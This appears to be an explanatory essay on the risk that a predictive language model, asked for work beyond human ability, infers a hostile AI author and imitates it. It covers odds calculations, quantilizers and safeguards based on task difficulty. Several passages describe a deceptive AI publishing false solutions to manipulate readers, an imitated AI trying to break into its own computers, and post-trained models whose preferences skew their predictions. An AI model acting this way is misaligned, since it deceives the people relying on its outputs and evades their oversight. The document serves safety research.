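# Detecting when a request to a predictive model exceeds human-level difficulty

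## Why asking a predictor for too much can be dangerous

A predictor is a model that outputs whatever it rates as most likely to follow, or accompany, the text it receives. Large language models start out as predictors. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous body of text until it predicts well what comes next. The resulting base model has learned to continue documents, which is different from answering questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?" A base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" because such questions often appear in quizzes, where the next line is another question.

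Someone who wants "Paris" has to change the text until an answer becomes the likely next line, for example by starting it with a few questions and their answers. This is called conditioning. The predictor treats the text it is given as observed and predicts what would occur in a world containing that text. A request consists of the text and the output wanted from it.

Conditioning a predictor on an observation changes what it infers about the past as well as what it predicts about the future. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that if somebody digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably in the ground today. A good predictor likewise infers which hidden state of the world best explains the text it is given, then predicts what else that world would contain. The user can only supply observations, such as a page with a person's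 name on it, and cannot make it true that a person wrote the page.

*Conditioning Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) gives a sample text that introduces "Alice", the world's best researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), who then does well on a set of research tasks. At least three authors fit that record: a capable and honest Alice, an overconfident human who got lucky, and a hostile AI that is pretending to cooperate until it can act. Their outputs so far may look the same, but their later outputs would differ.

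This habit of looking for the most likely explanation is usually reassuring, but it causes trouble when a request has no ordinary explanation. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, another essay from 2022, points out that a request for many paperclips should produce a story about someone buying them in a shop, because a predictor ranks outcomes by how likely they are, not by how well they serve a goal.

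### From a strong output to an imitated AI

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. Suppose a predictor has to explain an exceptionally strong game. In 1990, the best explanation was that exceptional human players had played it. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a computer. The explanation could change even if the moves were identical, because computers had become able to play at that level.

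The same shift can happen with any kind of work, and Hubinger and colleagues expect two trends to drive it. As AI systems write more of the internet, any given text is more likely to have an AI author. As the systems improve, high quality also becomes evidence of AI authorship. The researchers saw an early sign in GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, which wrote a bland article on the future of AI that ended with a statement that an AI writer had written it. When they put the question of authorship at the top of the article, the model named the author as "Sophia" instead. This is a single anecdote, and the model had some training beyond pretraining, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI. Still, it fits the idea that the model's prediction of the author changes as the text gets longer.

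Once an AI is more likely than a human to have written a text, the predictor continues it as that AI would. This is harmless if the AI is a chess engine or has good aims, but the predictor will favor a well-meaning author only if such authors are more probable. Hubinger and colleagues consider a request for a complete solution to the alignment problem, dated one year ahead. People are very unlikely to produce one by then. A deceptive AI publishing a false solution to manipulate its readers is also unlikely, but it may be the more likely of the two. In that case, the predictor's best guess at the document is the manipulative one.

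The predictor can attribute an output to an AI even if no such AI exists or appears in the training data. It only needs to assign some probability to one existing. That probability also limits what users can achieve by conditioning on carefully chosen observations, because a sufficiently capable AI could fake any of them. Once a human is less likely to have produced an output than such an AI is to exist, adding more reassuring details to the text does not help.

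Commenters on Jermyn's post disagreed about how often the hostile explanation would be the most likely one. One feared that if the text describes a sufficiently strange world, the most likely version of it is one where a deceptive AI took over some years ago and is now staging the scene. Someone replied by asking why that should be more likely than people simply having done something strange, and neither side gave numbers. Another commenter doubted that a model would simulate anybody, since a system such as AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein without simulating how it folds. That objection has some force for narrow technical outputs but less for an essay or a research plan, where the writer's aims shape nearly every sentence and a good prediction has to reflect them.

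A predictor can be dangerous in this way without being superhuman. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who does their best to act as a hostile superintelligence would. Taking that person's advice would be foolish, and hundreds of such researchers working together could pose an existential risk. The comparison shows that a predictor can imitate a superintelligence's hostile intent without matching its ability. A weak predictor's imitation may still be ineffective, and Hubinger and colleagues allow that an early model might imitate a deceptive AI so clumsily that the attempt serves as a warning. The amount of harm therefore depends on how well the predictor can imitate such an AI, which improves with each generation of models.

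The more likely misaligned AIs are, the more often the predictor will imitate one, so the risk is also greatest when people would most want the predictor's help. A safeguard has to prevent this imitation even when misaligned AIs are likely.

### Asking for less

Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies, including conditioning on worlds where a disaster has halted chip production and training only on text from before AI writing was common. Their simpler fallback is to accept that asking a predictor for anything beyond what people would plausibly produce is unsafe, and to keep requests within that limit. Careful conditioning might raise the limit from what an average person would write to the best that any group of people could do without AI, but no further. If a request calls for something no human society could achieve, the predictor will almost certainly treat the author as an AI.

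Asking a model for more than it can deliver raises the chance that it will imitate an AI, without improving its work. So a user could write a series of requests, each less probable than the one before, measure how the quality of the output changes, and stop when it no longer improves.

Splitting a large project into smaller requests is a way to ask for less without giving up the project. Each request might be for a proposed experiment, a criticism of an argument or a piece of code, which a competent person could supply in reasonable time. Hubinger and colleagues favour running these requests side by side and warn against feeding one output into the next request. A year's worth of research that appears overnight is stranger to observe than the same research after a year, so a chain of modest requests can add up to an excessive one. They also note that many separate runs give many chances of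 getting a deceptive author, unless the author is deceptive in all of them or in none. They are therefore pessimistic about most schemes that break a problem down and reuse the answers, and splitting is at best a partial remedy.

It also works only if somebody notices when a part is too hard. A check for this can stop a request before anyone runs it, or stop an output before anyone uses it. Stopping the request is more valuable. Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that just reading what a predictor expects a hostile superintelligence to write is fatal, since the text may persuade its reader, and they mention that an imitated AI might even try to break into the computers it runs on. This worst-case assumption was certainly too strong for the models of 2023, but it explains why a reviewer who reads every output cannot be the only safeguard.

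In either position, the check uses difficulty as a proxy for the risk that the model will imitate a hostile author. A request beyond human ability may still lead the model to imitate a harmless author, as with chess, and blocking it wastes useful work. An easy request can also lead the model to imitate a hostile author if the surrounding text suggests one. The check covers only cases where the model imitates an AI because people could not have done the work.

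### Whether today's models are still predictors

All of this assumes that the model is a predictor, but few people use base models now. After pretraining, developers train the model further on sample answers and on people's preferences between answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The handbook quoted above describes this post-training as turning the predictor into something that behaves.

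Hubinger and colleagues asked in 2023 whether the product is still a predictor, only with a condition built in, such as "the following is a conversation with a helpful assistant". They called this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and thought it plausible but uncertain. In its favour they cited a mathematical result by Korbak and co-workers. If training rewards the model but also penalises it for drifting from the base model, the ideal end point gives each text *x* a probability

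p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β),

where p₀ is the base model's probability, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. This has the form of a Bayesian update: the base model supplies the prior and the reward plays the part of the evidence. A large β means a mild update, and as β approaches zero the reward overrides everything else. Real training often stops well short of this end point or uses a looser penalty, and Hubinger and colleagues did not think the result strictly holds there. They also described how the hypothesis could fail. A base model needs machinery for predicting people who pursue goals, and training might keep that machinery, discard the rest, and leave a model that pursues a goal itself.

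*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for continuity. The three Anthropic researchers hold that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Much of their evidence concerns training that generalizes in unexpected ways. A model trained only to write insecure code starts to express a wish to harm people, but the effect disappears if the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code. This is hard to explain if the model is just learning a skill, but easy if it is inferring what kind of character would write such code. In another test, the researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, mentioning the need to hide a secret goal, and the model gave the goal as "making paperclips", a standard goal for villainous AIs in fiction. Nothing in its post-training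 would plausibly have rewarded that answer. The result resembles, on a small scale, the imitation that Hubinger and colleagues fear.

Other work also suggests this. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training on stories about human characters can pass their traits on to the assistant, even though the stories contain no direct evidence about what the assistant is like. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal directions corresponding to character traits can be found within the first 0.22% of pretraining in OLMo-3, an open model, and that the same directions still largely work for steering models after post-training.

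Yet Marks and colleagues also report a result that no pure predictor should give. They wrote a user's message that promised a harmless dice calculation if a coin landed heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. Then they let Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete the user's sentence about how the coin had landed. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the model leaned towards whichever side led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually stayed near even odds. The character view can still explain this if the Assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes. But when a model's preferences shift its predictions, its probabilities no longer reflect what is likely, and a check that relies on them will be distorted too.

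*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict the choices of 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The gap is small but growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a similar drift in their prose away from naturally occurring human text. Both findings are consistent with the conditioning view, since a predictor conditioned on being an AI assistant should resemble people less. But this would still be a concern, because the model would start out predicting an AI author before anyone had asked it for anything difficult.

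Sceptics point mainly to reinforcement learning. The forum post *how does reinforcement learning affect models* grants that a small amount may only select among characters, but argues that a large amount rewards whatever works, human-like or not. As evidence, it cites written reasoning that becomes harder for people to read. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows one form of the change in experiments with small models in a puzzle game. Before reinforcement learning, the model hedged between options about as often as the player whose games it had learned from, but afterwards it made decisions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares two stages of one model's training and judges that its pursuit of reward most plausibly grew between them, although the more visible signs stayed roughly flat.

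*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a reply to Marks and colleagues, accepts the character view but argues that it doesn't help at high ability. No training text comes from a real superintelligence, so a model pushed to that level has to extrapolate how its character would behave. A commenter replied that traits built up during training would more likely persist than be guessed afresh at some threshold.

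Marks and colleagues expect that much larger post-training could make models less like their base models, but they did not find that their account became less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal. The evidence best fits models that still draw heavily on learned characters but also have preferences of their own in addition to prediction. A difficulty check is still partly useful for such a model, because a request beyond human ability can still lead it to imitate an AI. To the extent that the model has become an agent with its own aims, splitting the work into human-sized pieces does not remove the danger, because such an agent can mislead its users on easy tasks as well as hard ones.

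## What "beyond human level" can mean

"Too hard for people" can mean several things, so a check on difficulty has to define it. For example, a user might request a proof of a famous open problem, dated next month. Could any group of mathematicians write the proof in a month, and how likely is it that they would? Does the predictor attribute the proof to an AI? Can the predictor prove the theorem itself? Could people tell a correct proof from a flawed one? These questions often have different answers, and each needs its own kind of check.

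| Question | Exact meaning | Checks that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Could people produce it? (the human ceiling) | Some group, working without AI, would succeed within a stated time in a stated share of attempts | Human baselines (records of how often and how fast people complete a task) and difficulty estimators (methods that predict this) |
| How probable is it that they would have? (natural probability) | The chance that the situation or output would come about with no manipulative AI behind it | Estimates of the odds and, more loosely, the probability a model gives to the text |
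| Does the predictor attribute it to an AI? (authorship credence) | The probability the predictor gives to an AI, rather than a person, having written the text | Asking the predictor who the author is |
| Can the predictor do it? (ability) | The share of attempts in which its output meets the standard | Trials on tasks with known answers |
| Could people check it? (checkability) | People with ordinary tools can tell a good output from a bad one in a stated time | Human reviewers, proof checkers and evaluator models (second models that judge the output) |

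The human ceiling has to include a success rate, because anyone who can type could produce any text by luck. For natural probability, Hubinger and colleagues point out that the predictor's estimate is the one that counts. A predictor that models international politics more accurately than its user does may assign a nuclear war a much lower probability than the user would. In that case, a request that mentions such a war is riskier than the user would expect.

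### From the median human to the human ceiling

Hubinger and colleagues describe a range of levels at which the limit on safe requests might lie. The lowest is what a median human would do. A somewhat higher level is what a single researcher could do at their best. A predictor could imitate a researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood, and a long run of such days would produce more than the real person achieves. The highest level, which they call "max human", includes any task that a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years.

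Another definition from the same source sets the limit at anything a conceivable human society could do, which is much higher. The definition based on the five-year group is more useful, since one can at least imagine running the trial.

The bottom of this range describes what a person would probably do, while the top describes what people could do if everything went well. A user can narrow the gap by writing a text about a strong team with years to work, which makes strong work less surprising. But the predictor also has to assign the team a high enough probability. One excellent day is normal for a good researcher, but a hundred in a row would be very unlikely, even though each is within that person's ability.

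### Cases where the answers differ

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two secret primes. A computer can instantly check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, but no group can feasibly find the pair with published methods. A request for the factors is therefore far beyond human ability but trivial to check. The predictor presumably can't find them either, so it will likely output two wrong numbers, along with whatever else the imagined author might write. Multiplying the numbers doesn't check any accompanying explanation.

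Hubinger and colleagues use RSA-2048 to show that users cannot fake every observation. A user who writes a news report from a future in which somebody has factored this number must leave the factors out or invent them, and a predictor that can multiply would detect invented factors. It may then treat the report as a made-up prompt and continue it as a longer prompt. So a low natural probability does not always lead to a high authorship credence, because a strange text can have other explanations.

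The order of a text also affects how hard it is to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *GPTs are predictors not imitators* describes a hypothetical web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its prime factors. Anyone with a computer can write such a line by choosing two primes and multiplying them. A predictor reads the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which may be too hard for the model.

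Guessing a password correctly is improbable but takes no skill. A stranger has about a 1 in 3 × 10²¹ chance of guessing a random password of twelve letters and digits on the first try, yet a difficulty estimator would rate typing twelve characters as easy. If the stranger did log in, the predictor would assign more probability to explanations other than luck, such as a leaked list or a note under the keyboard. Both involve only people, so the natural probability of the login is much higher than the probability of a lucky guess. Hubinger and colleagues are more concerned about luck that has no ordinary explanation. If a text reports a convenient result from a truly random number generator, the predictor may assign more probability to the whole scene being a simulation, where convenient results are easy to arrange.

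A competent group could write a year's worth of research, and reviewers could check it as they would any other research. It is beyond human level only when it appears too quickly, such as in one night. A difficulty estimator that reads the task but ignores the date would not flag it. Hubinger and colleagues expect that if a user keeps feeding such results back in, the predictor will eventually infer, correctly, that a predictive model like itself wrote them. They still consider this dangerous, because the model it infers to be the most likely author may not be aligned.

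When an ordinary essay is in a chatbot's style, the probability that an AI wrote it is high, but everything else about it looks safe. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote a bland article about the future of AI that ended by crediting an AI writer. Most people who write for a living could have produced it in an hour, so no check on difficulty would flag it, though an AI that writes bland articles is probably harmless.

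### Proofs that people did not find

Recent mathematics provides harder cases, such as the invariant subspace problem. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every linear transformation maps at least one line into itself. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Such spaces extend ordinary geometry, and physicists use them in quantum mechanics.

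*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, recounts decades of attempts to solve the invariant subspace problem. Aronszajn and Smith proved in 1954 that the answer is yes for a special class of operators, and Lomonosov widened the class in 1973. Enflo and Read found counterexamples in the 1980s, but only in the more general Banach spaces. In 2013, Gallardo and Cowen announced a proof that the answer is yes for all Hilbert spaces, but a gap came to light within days and they withdrew it. Enflo posted another claimed proof of the same result in 2023.

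On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that proves the answer is no. The paper constructs an operator as the limit of simpler operators on finite-dimensional spaces of increasing dimension. It then shows that assuming this operator has an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction.

People can check this result. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, accepted a formal version. Matemáticas y sus fronteras adds that a person has to compare the Lean statement with the one in the paper, because no machine confirms that they match. Go Check Yourself made this comparison for the main theorem and ran the proof through three separate checkers (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). Within days, the mathematician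 Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation for human readers.

It is less clear whether people could have found the proof. Experts can follow all five pages, yet decades of work had not produced them. The answer also depends on what the group knows when it starts. While working on the proof, Claude read a construction taken from an October 2026 OpenAI result on a related, easier question, and it had its own proof nine days later. A group that started in November would have had that construction, unlike one that started in September, and might well have finished within five years.

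Natural probability is easier to estimate, at least roughly. About seventy years without a solution suggest a one or two percent chance of finding one in any given year, which is low but much higher than the chance of guessing the password. Authorship credence would depend more on the date of the training text than on the difficulty of the proof. A predictor trained on text up to 2015 would probably attribute the five pages to a mathematician, while one trained on text that covers December 2026 would attribute them to Claude.

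The Jacobian conjecture is a clearer example of the difference between ability and probability. The conjecture is that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed by another polynomial map, and mathematicians had tried to settle the general version since 1939. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a counterexample in more than two dimensions that was short enough for a post on X. In 2017, a commenter on a mathematics forum had remarked that for all anyone knew, "some smart undergraduate can simply write a formula" that would refute the conjecture. The commenter was right that a student could write one, but nobody had done it in 87 years, so a request for that formula would have had a low natural probability.

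Checkability has two parts, confirming that a result is true and understanding why. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, shows that people can do the first without the second. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean code. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups that maintain Lean and its main library certified it within a day, while the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understands it yet. According to Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026), Michael Rubinstein is writing a 265-page guide, but in the November draft a central part of the argument still relied on the code. Confirmation without understanding is enough for a theorem, but it would not be enough for a research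 plan, which has no formal statement for a machine to verify.

Hubinger and colleagues had hoped that the first models able to transform the world would not exceed human ability, so that people could safely use them to help align the next ones. That hope now looks doubtful in mathematics.

### Predictors that outperform everyone they imitate

Claude has had much training beyond prediction, so we can't tell from these proofs how far imitation alone can go. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies that question directly, and defines transcendence as a model scoring higher on average than the best of the experts who produced its training data.

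In their simplest setting, *k* experts answer the same kinds of questions equally often. A perfect predictor then learns the average of their behavior,

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x),

where fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x*. Its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best one. So a predictor that samples faithfully never transcends its experts in this setting, however much data it has.

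The result changes when the user lowers the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favors its most likely answer. At a temperature near zero, the model always gives the answer with the most combined support, which works like a majority vote. If the experts make different mistakes, the vote cancels many of them out.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models on human chess games from Lichess, excluding players above a certain rating. At very low temperature, models that had seen only players rated up to 1000 or 1300 played at around 1500. Most of the improvement came from much better moves in a small number of positions. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed them, and the researchers suggest this is because its data were less varied. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble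 a 2000 player in the same way.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the idea using made-up facts and simulated experts. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, a model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. They also describe two other routes. If experts write mostly about what they know, the model can learn whose answer to use for each topic, and so do well even when non-experts share the same misconception. A model can also combine facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone, as a cryptographer and a lawyer might work out together whether an algorithm is legal.

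These results show why the human ceiling should refer to groups of people. A model can beat every individual in its data by doing what a committee could do, without having to imitate an AI. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not. Their strongest model was also far weaker than the best human players.

Low temperature may still create a problem. Suppose a player makes a serious mistake on 5% of moves, independently each time. The chance of a 40-move game without one is about 13%, and it shrinks as the game gets longer. A model that always picks the most likely move may therefore produce a record that none of the players it learned from would be likely to produce. When the model then conditions on that record, a stronger player becomes a better explanation for the moves so far. The chess experiments did not test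 whether this happens. If it does, a user can raise the standard of a request by lowering the temperature, even if the prompt stays the same.

In his essay, Yudkowsky gives a different reason why imitation need not stop at human level. Predicting which mistake a person will make can take more intelligence than making it, just as an actor who plays a clumsy character need not be clumsy. Unlike the averaging result, which is about what the predictor writes, this argument is about what it can work out. A very capable predictor may still produce mediocre work if it predicts that the author is mediocre. To draw on its full ability, a user has to make a more capable author plausible, and doing so can also lead it to imitate an AI.

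### Which question matters for the danger

The danger depends most on the probability the predictor assigns to a hostile AI having written the text, and none of the five questions measures exactly that.

Authorship credence comes closest to tracking the risk of a hostile author, but it also counts harmless AIs. The chatbot-style essay and the invariant subspace proof would both score high without suggesting hostility. Natural probability matters because it measures how strong the innocent explanations are, and the hostile explanation becomes the most likely one only when they are weaker. The human ceiling matters only through its effect on natural probability, since people probably did not produce work that is beyond them. But the Jacobian counterexample shows that work people probably did not produce can still be within their ability.

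The predictor's ability affects how much harm it could do by imitating a hostile AI, and checkability affects how much of that harm people could catch. Neither determines whether the predictor imitates one.

Human ability may be only a distant stand-in for the probability of a hostile author, but it is useful for a safeguard because people can measure it without relying on the model. They can run a trial with human volunteers. The probability itself exists only inside the predictor, and a predictor that is already imitating a hostile author may give a misleading answer when asked about it.

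### Whether human ability is too vague to be a threshold

One objection is that difficulty has no single scale on which to mark a human level. A reply to Yudkowsky's essay argues that one system's ability to do a task that another cannot is little evidence of which is more capable overall. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number, which a person cannot memorize, but people can do many things that phones cannot. The reply calls GPT-4 superhuman in breadth, because no individual could model the writing of all humanity, but notes that the model needs more data than people do to learn a pattern.

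The definition of the human ceiling has similar problems. "Without AI" presumably allows a calculator, but whether it allows a chess program is unclear. "Perfect conditions" could mean a quiet office or unlimited funding. As the invariant subspace problem shows, what a group can do in five years may also depend on a paper that came out last month.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can locate the ceiling precisely, but a safeguard may not need a precise ceiling. It can set a separate limit for each kind of task, well below the level where the doubt begins. If an ordinary programmer can usually write a piece of code in an afternoon, people can agree that the task is far below the ceiling even if they disagree about whether the best team in the world could write something ten or a hundred times harder.

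This reply works best for familiar tasks with clear results, but the lower the limit, the more harmless requests it blocks. Hubinger and colleagues think that conditioning can reduce the overall risk from AI only if work above the median human level, though still below the ceiling, makes a real difference. A limit that allows only everyday tasks may be safe but achieve little, unless many small pieces of work add up to something valuable.

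A low limit also has to take account of the date and the surrounding text, or it will allow a request for a year's worth of research that appears overnight. The limit also has to change with the date. Hubinger and colleagues expect that the further into the future a request is set, the less improbable it has to be before the predictor imitates a deceptive AI, because the future probably contains more powerful AIs. A limit that left enough margin for a document dated 2023 may leave too little for one dated 2030, even if the task is the same and people are just as good at it.

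## How improbable a request, or a chain of requests, may be

Whether a predictor imitates a hostile AI depends on how probable it is that such an AI wrote the text, compared with the ordinary explanations. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger, 2022) uses this comparison in a short calculation to set a rough limit on how improbable a request may be.

### The odds rule

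Suppose the predictor considers two possibilities. Either a manipulative AI exists (M), or the world is "natural" and contains no such AI. The request then presents some situation as observed (E), such as a published solution to a hard problem. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives

P(M|E) / P(not M|E) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × [P(E|M) / P(E|not M)].

The left side is the odds of a manipulative AI after the predictor has read the request. The first bracket is the odds before it read anything. The second bracket is the chance that such an AI would bring the situation about, divided by the situation's natural probability.

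Lucassen and Hubinger assume that the AI knows people query predictors, foresees what they will ask, and can make events match. The top of the second bracket is then about 1, which leaves

posterior odds = prior odds ÷ natural probability.

With prior odds of 1 in 10,000, the rule gives these results:

| Natural probability of the request | Odds of a manipulative AI | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
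| 1 in 2 | 1 to 5,000 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 100 | about 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 100 to 1 | about 99% |

The hostile explanation becomes more likely than the natural one when the probability of the requested thing happening naturally is lower than the prior odds that a hostile AI exists. The risk never falls below 1 in 10,000, even if the requested thing is certain to happen, because the AI might exist anyway.

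The natural probability of a proof settling the invariant subspace problem in a given year was roughly one or two percent. A predictor with these prior odds and no knowledge of the actual proof would therefore put the risk at between 0.5% and 1%. That is a large risk to take for one theorem if a manipulative answer could be catastrophic. A request for a superhuman chess game passes easily, because harmless engines can produce such games and so their natural probability is high.

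The prior odds in the table are only an example, and nobody has measured them for a real predictor. If they were 1 in 100, a request with a natural probability of 1 in 100 would carry a risk of 50% instead of 1%. One commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* feared that the odds would be high because a prior favouring worlds with short descriptions also favours hostile intelligences. Jermyn replied that a language model's prior comes from its training text and that there is no obvious reason for it to favour short descriptions. This reply is reassuring if the text comes from a world without powerful AI, but much less so if that world is full of it.

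### A bound that needs fewer assumptions

A weaker result holds however capable the AI is. Bayes' rule also gives

P(M|E) = P(E|M) · P(M) / P(E) ≤ P(M) / P(E),

because P(E|M) cannot exceed 1. P(E) is the total probability of the situation, whether it came about naturally or not. Conditioning on something with a probability of 1 in 10 can therefore make a manipulative AI at most ten times as probable. The same limit applies to every other unwanted explanation, such as a hoax or an incompetent author who got lucky, including those the user has not thought of.

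Jessica Taylor derived the same kind of limit for agents that choose actions. She was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) summarises the work. An agent that always picks the action with the highest score may find a disastrous action that the score doesn't penalise. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the top fraction *q* by score. If *q* is 0.1, each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as before, and the rest are never picked. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution, or 100 times if *q* is 0.01, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Conditioning works the same way, with P(E) in place of *q*.

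In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Jermyn considered using a predictor trained on human text as a quantilizer's base distribution, with the user taking many samples and keeping the best. The best of a thousand samples will be better work than a single sample, but choosing it also favours rarer authors, such as a biologist having the best day of their life or a deceptive AI posing as one. Jermyn concluded that quantilizing adds little safety at a given level of power, since whatever makes the output stronger also weakens the safety guarantee.

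Commenters noted that the guarantee means nothing if the possible loss has no upper bound, since ten times an unlimited loss is still unlimited. One of them also expected the main danger to come from a base distribution that was already unsafe, and thought the loss of safety from filtering was fairly unimportant. In terms of the odds rule, that commenter worries more about the prior odds than about the natural probability.

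Ryan Carey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, pointed out that the guarantee is weak for a language model. If *q* is the probability that a person would write the exact prompt, it is tiny for any prompt longer than a few words. The bound then allows almost any risk, though the actual risk isn't necessarily high. Most of a long prompt's improbability comes from its wording, which would be about as hard to predict whether or not the world contained a manipulative AI. This part cancels out in the odds rule, leaving the improbability of what the prompt describes.

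### Whether the AI can foresee the request

That cancellation would fail if the AI could foresee everything, down to the wording, as Lucassen and Hubinger's assumption literally implies. Jermyn questioned the assumption in the comments on their post. If the AI has to guess what people will ask and is right with probability *p*, the request multiplies the odds by *p* divided by the natural probability. With prior odds of 1 in 10,000 and an equal natural probability, the risk would be about 1% if *p* were 1 in 100, compared with 50% if the AI always guessed right. Hubinger and colleagues likewise allow that the limit on safe requests moves down if the AI guesses poorly.

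Jermyn proposed using chance to make guessing harder. Someone could prepare ten conditions that would serve equally well and pick one at random, so that the AI would have at most a 1 in 10 chance of guessing it. There might even be a thousand weather patterns to choose from, any of which would push the imagined world's politics in a useful direction.

Lucassen replied with an example in which four helpful events each have a natural probability of 1/4 and only one can happen. If the user picks one at random, the AI guesses it a quarter of the time, which matches its natural probability, so the odds stay the same. One of the four was bound to happen anyway, so the user would have got the same help without any condition. If each event instead has a natural probability of 1/8, the AI still guesses correctly a quarter of the time, so the odds double. They would also double if the user conditioned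 on "one of these four events happened", which has a natural probability of 1/2.

The same holds for any number *k* of such events, each with natural probability *c*. Choosing one at random multiplies the odds by (1/*k*)/*c* and the broader condition multiplies them by 1/(*kc*), which are equal. The events must be mutually exclusive, because otherwise the AI could arrange all of them instead of guessing. Jermyn accepted the argument and concluded that users should choose the least specific condition that achieves their aim. Lucassen still wanted a rigorous proof before abandoning random choice, which might help in more complicated situations.

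Lucassen's reply answers the proposal to use chance but not the original objection. An AI might fail to foresee a request because it is obscure. But the most useful requests are also the easiest to foresee. Any AI that knew about predictors would expect somebody to ask for a solution to the alignment problem.

The advice to be unspecific is useful in either case. Each added detail that must be true lowers the natural probability, so a text in which three named researchers endorse a result is less probable than one in which some experts do. Lucassen and Hubinger also suggest using hindsight. If one research programme failed, and people can now see that a rival would have worked and lost only by accident, a world in which the rival won may be both useful and fairly probable.

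### When a request is not worth making

A user always has an alternative to a risky request, even if it is only to do nothing. Lucassen and Hubinger say a user should never condition on an event whose probability is lower than the prior odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds that the best alternative succeeds.

To see why, suppose the request succeeds whenever no manipulative AI is involved, which is the most favourable case. Its odds of success are then the natural probability divided by the prior odds. They exceed the alternative's odds only if

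natural probability > prior odds × odds that the alternative succeeds.

At prior odds of 1 in 10,000, an alternative with a 50% chance of success sets the limit at 1 in 10,000. An alternative with a 90% chance has odds of 9 to 1, so the limit rises to 9 in 10,000. With a 10% chance, the limit falls to 1 in 90,000.

This last figure shows how permissive the rule is. It would allow a request with a natural probability of 1 in 50,000, even though the predictor would then put the chance of a manipulative AI at 83%, because the remaining 17% still exceeds the alternative's 10%. Lucassen and Hubinger treat the limit as an extreme that nobody should approach, since doing so would take extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts. They also note that stopping is one of the alternatives. They assume that no manipulative AI exists in the real world, so the prospects of stopping improve with each request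 that goes well, and at some point another request is no longer worth the risk.

They make a similar comparison between carrying out a plan and asking a predictor what would follow if the plan succeeded. Let *n* be the probability that an unconditioned prediction is natural and *c* the chance that the plan works. The request then succeeds with probability

nc / (nc + 1 − n),

and this exceeds *c* whenever *c* is less than 2 − 1/*n*. If *n* is 0.9, a plan with a 10% chance in reality has a 47% chance as a request. If *n* is one half or less, the request is never better. The comparison treats a failed plan and a manipulative answer as equally final, so it makes the request look too attractive if people could recover from a failed plan and try again.

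### Whose probabilities, and at what date

The probabilities in these formulas are the predictor's, which can be much lower than the user's. A user who estimates the natural probability of a request at 1 in 100 will expect a risk of 1%, but if the predictor assigns it a probability of 1 in 100,000, the risk is 91%.

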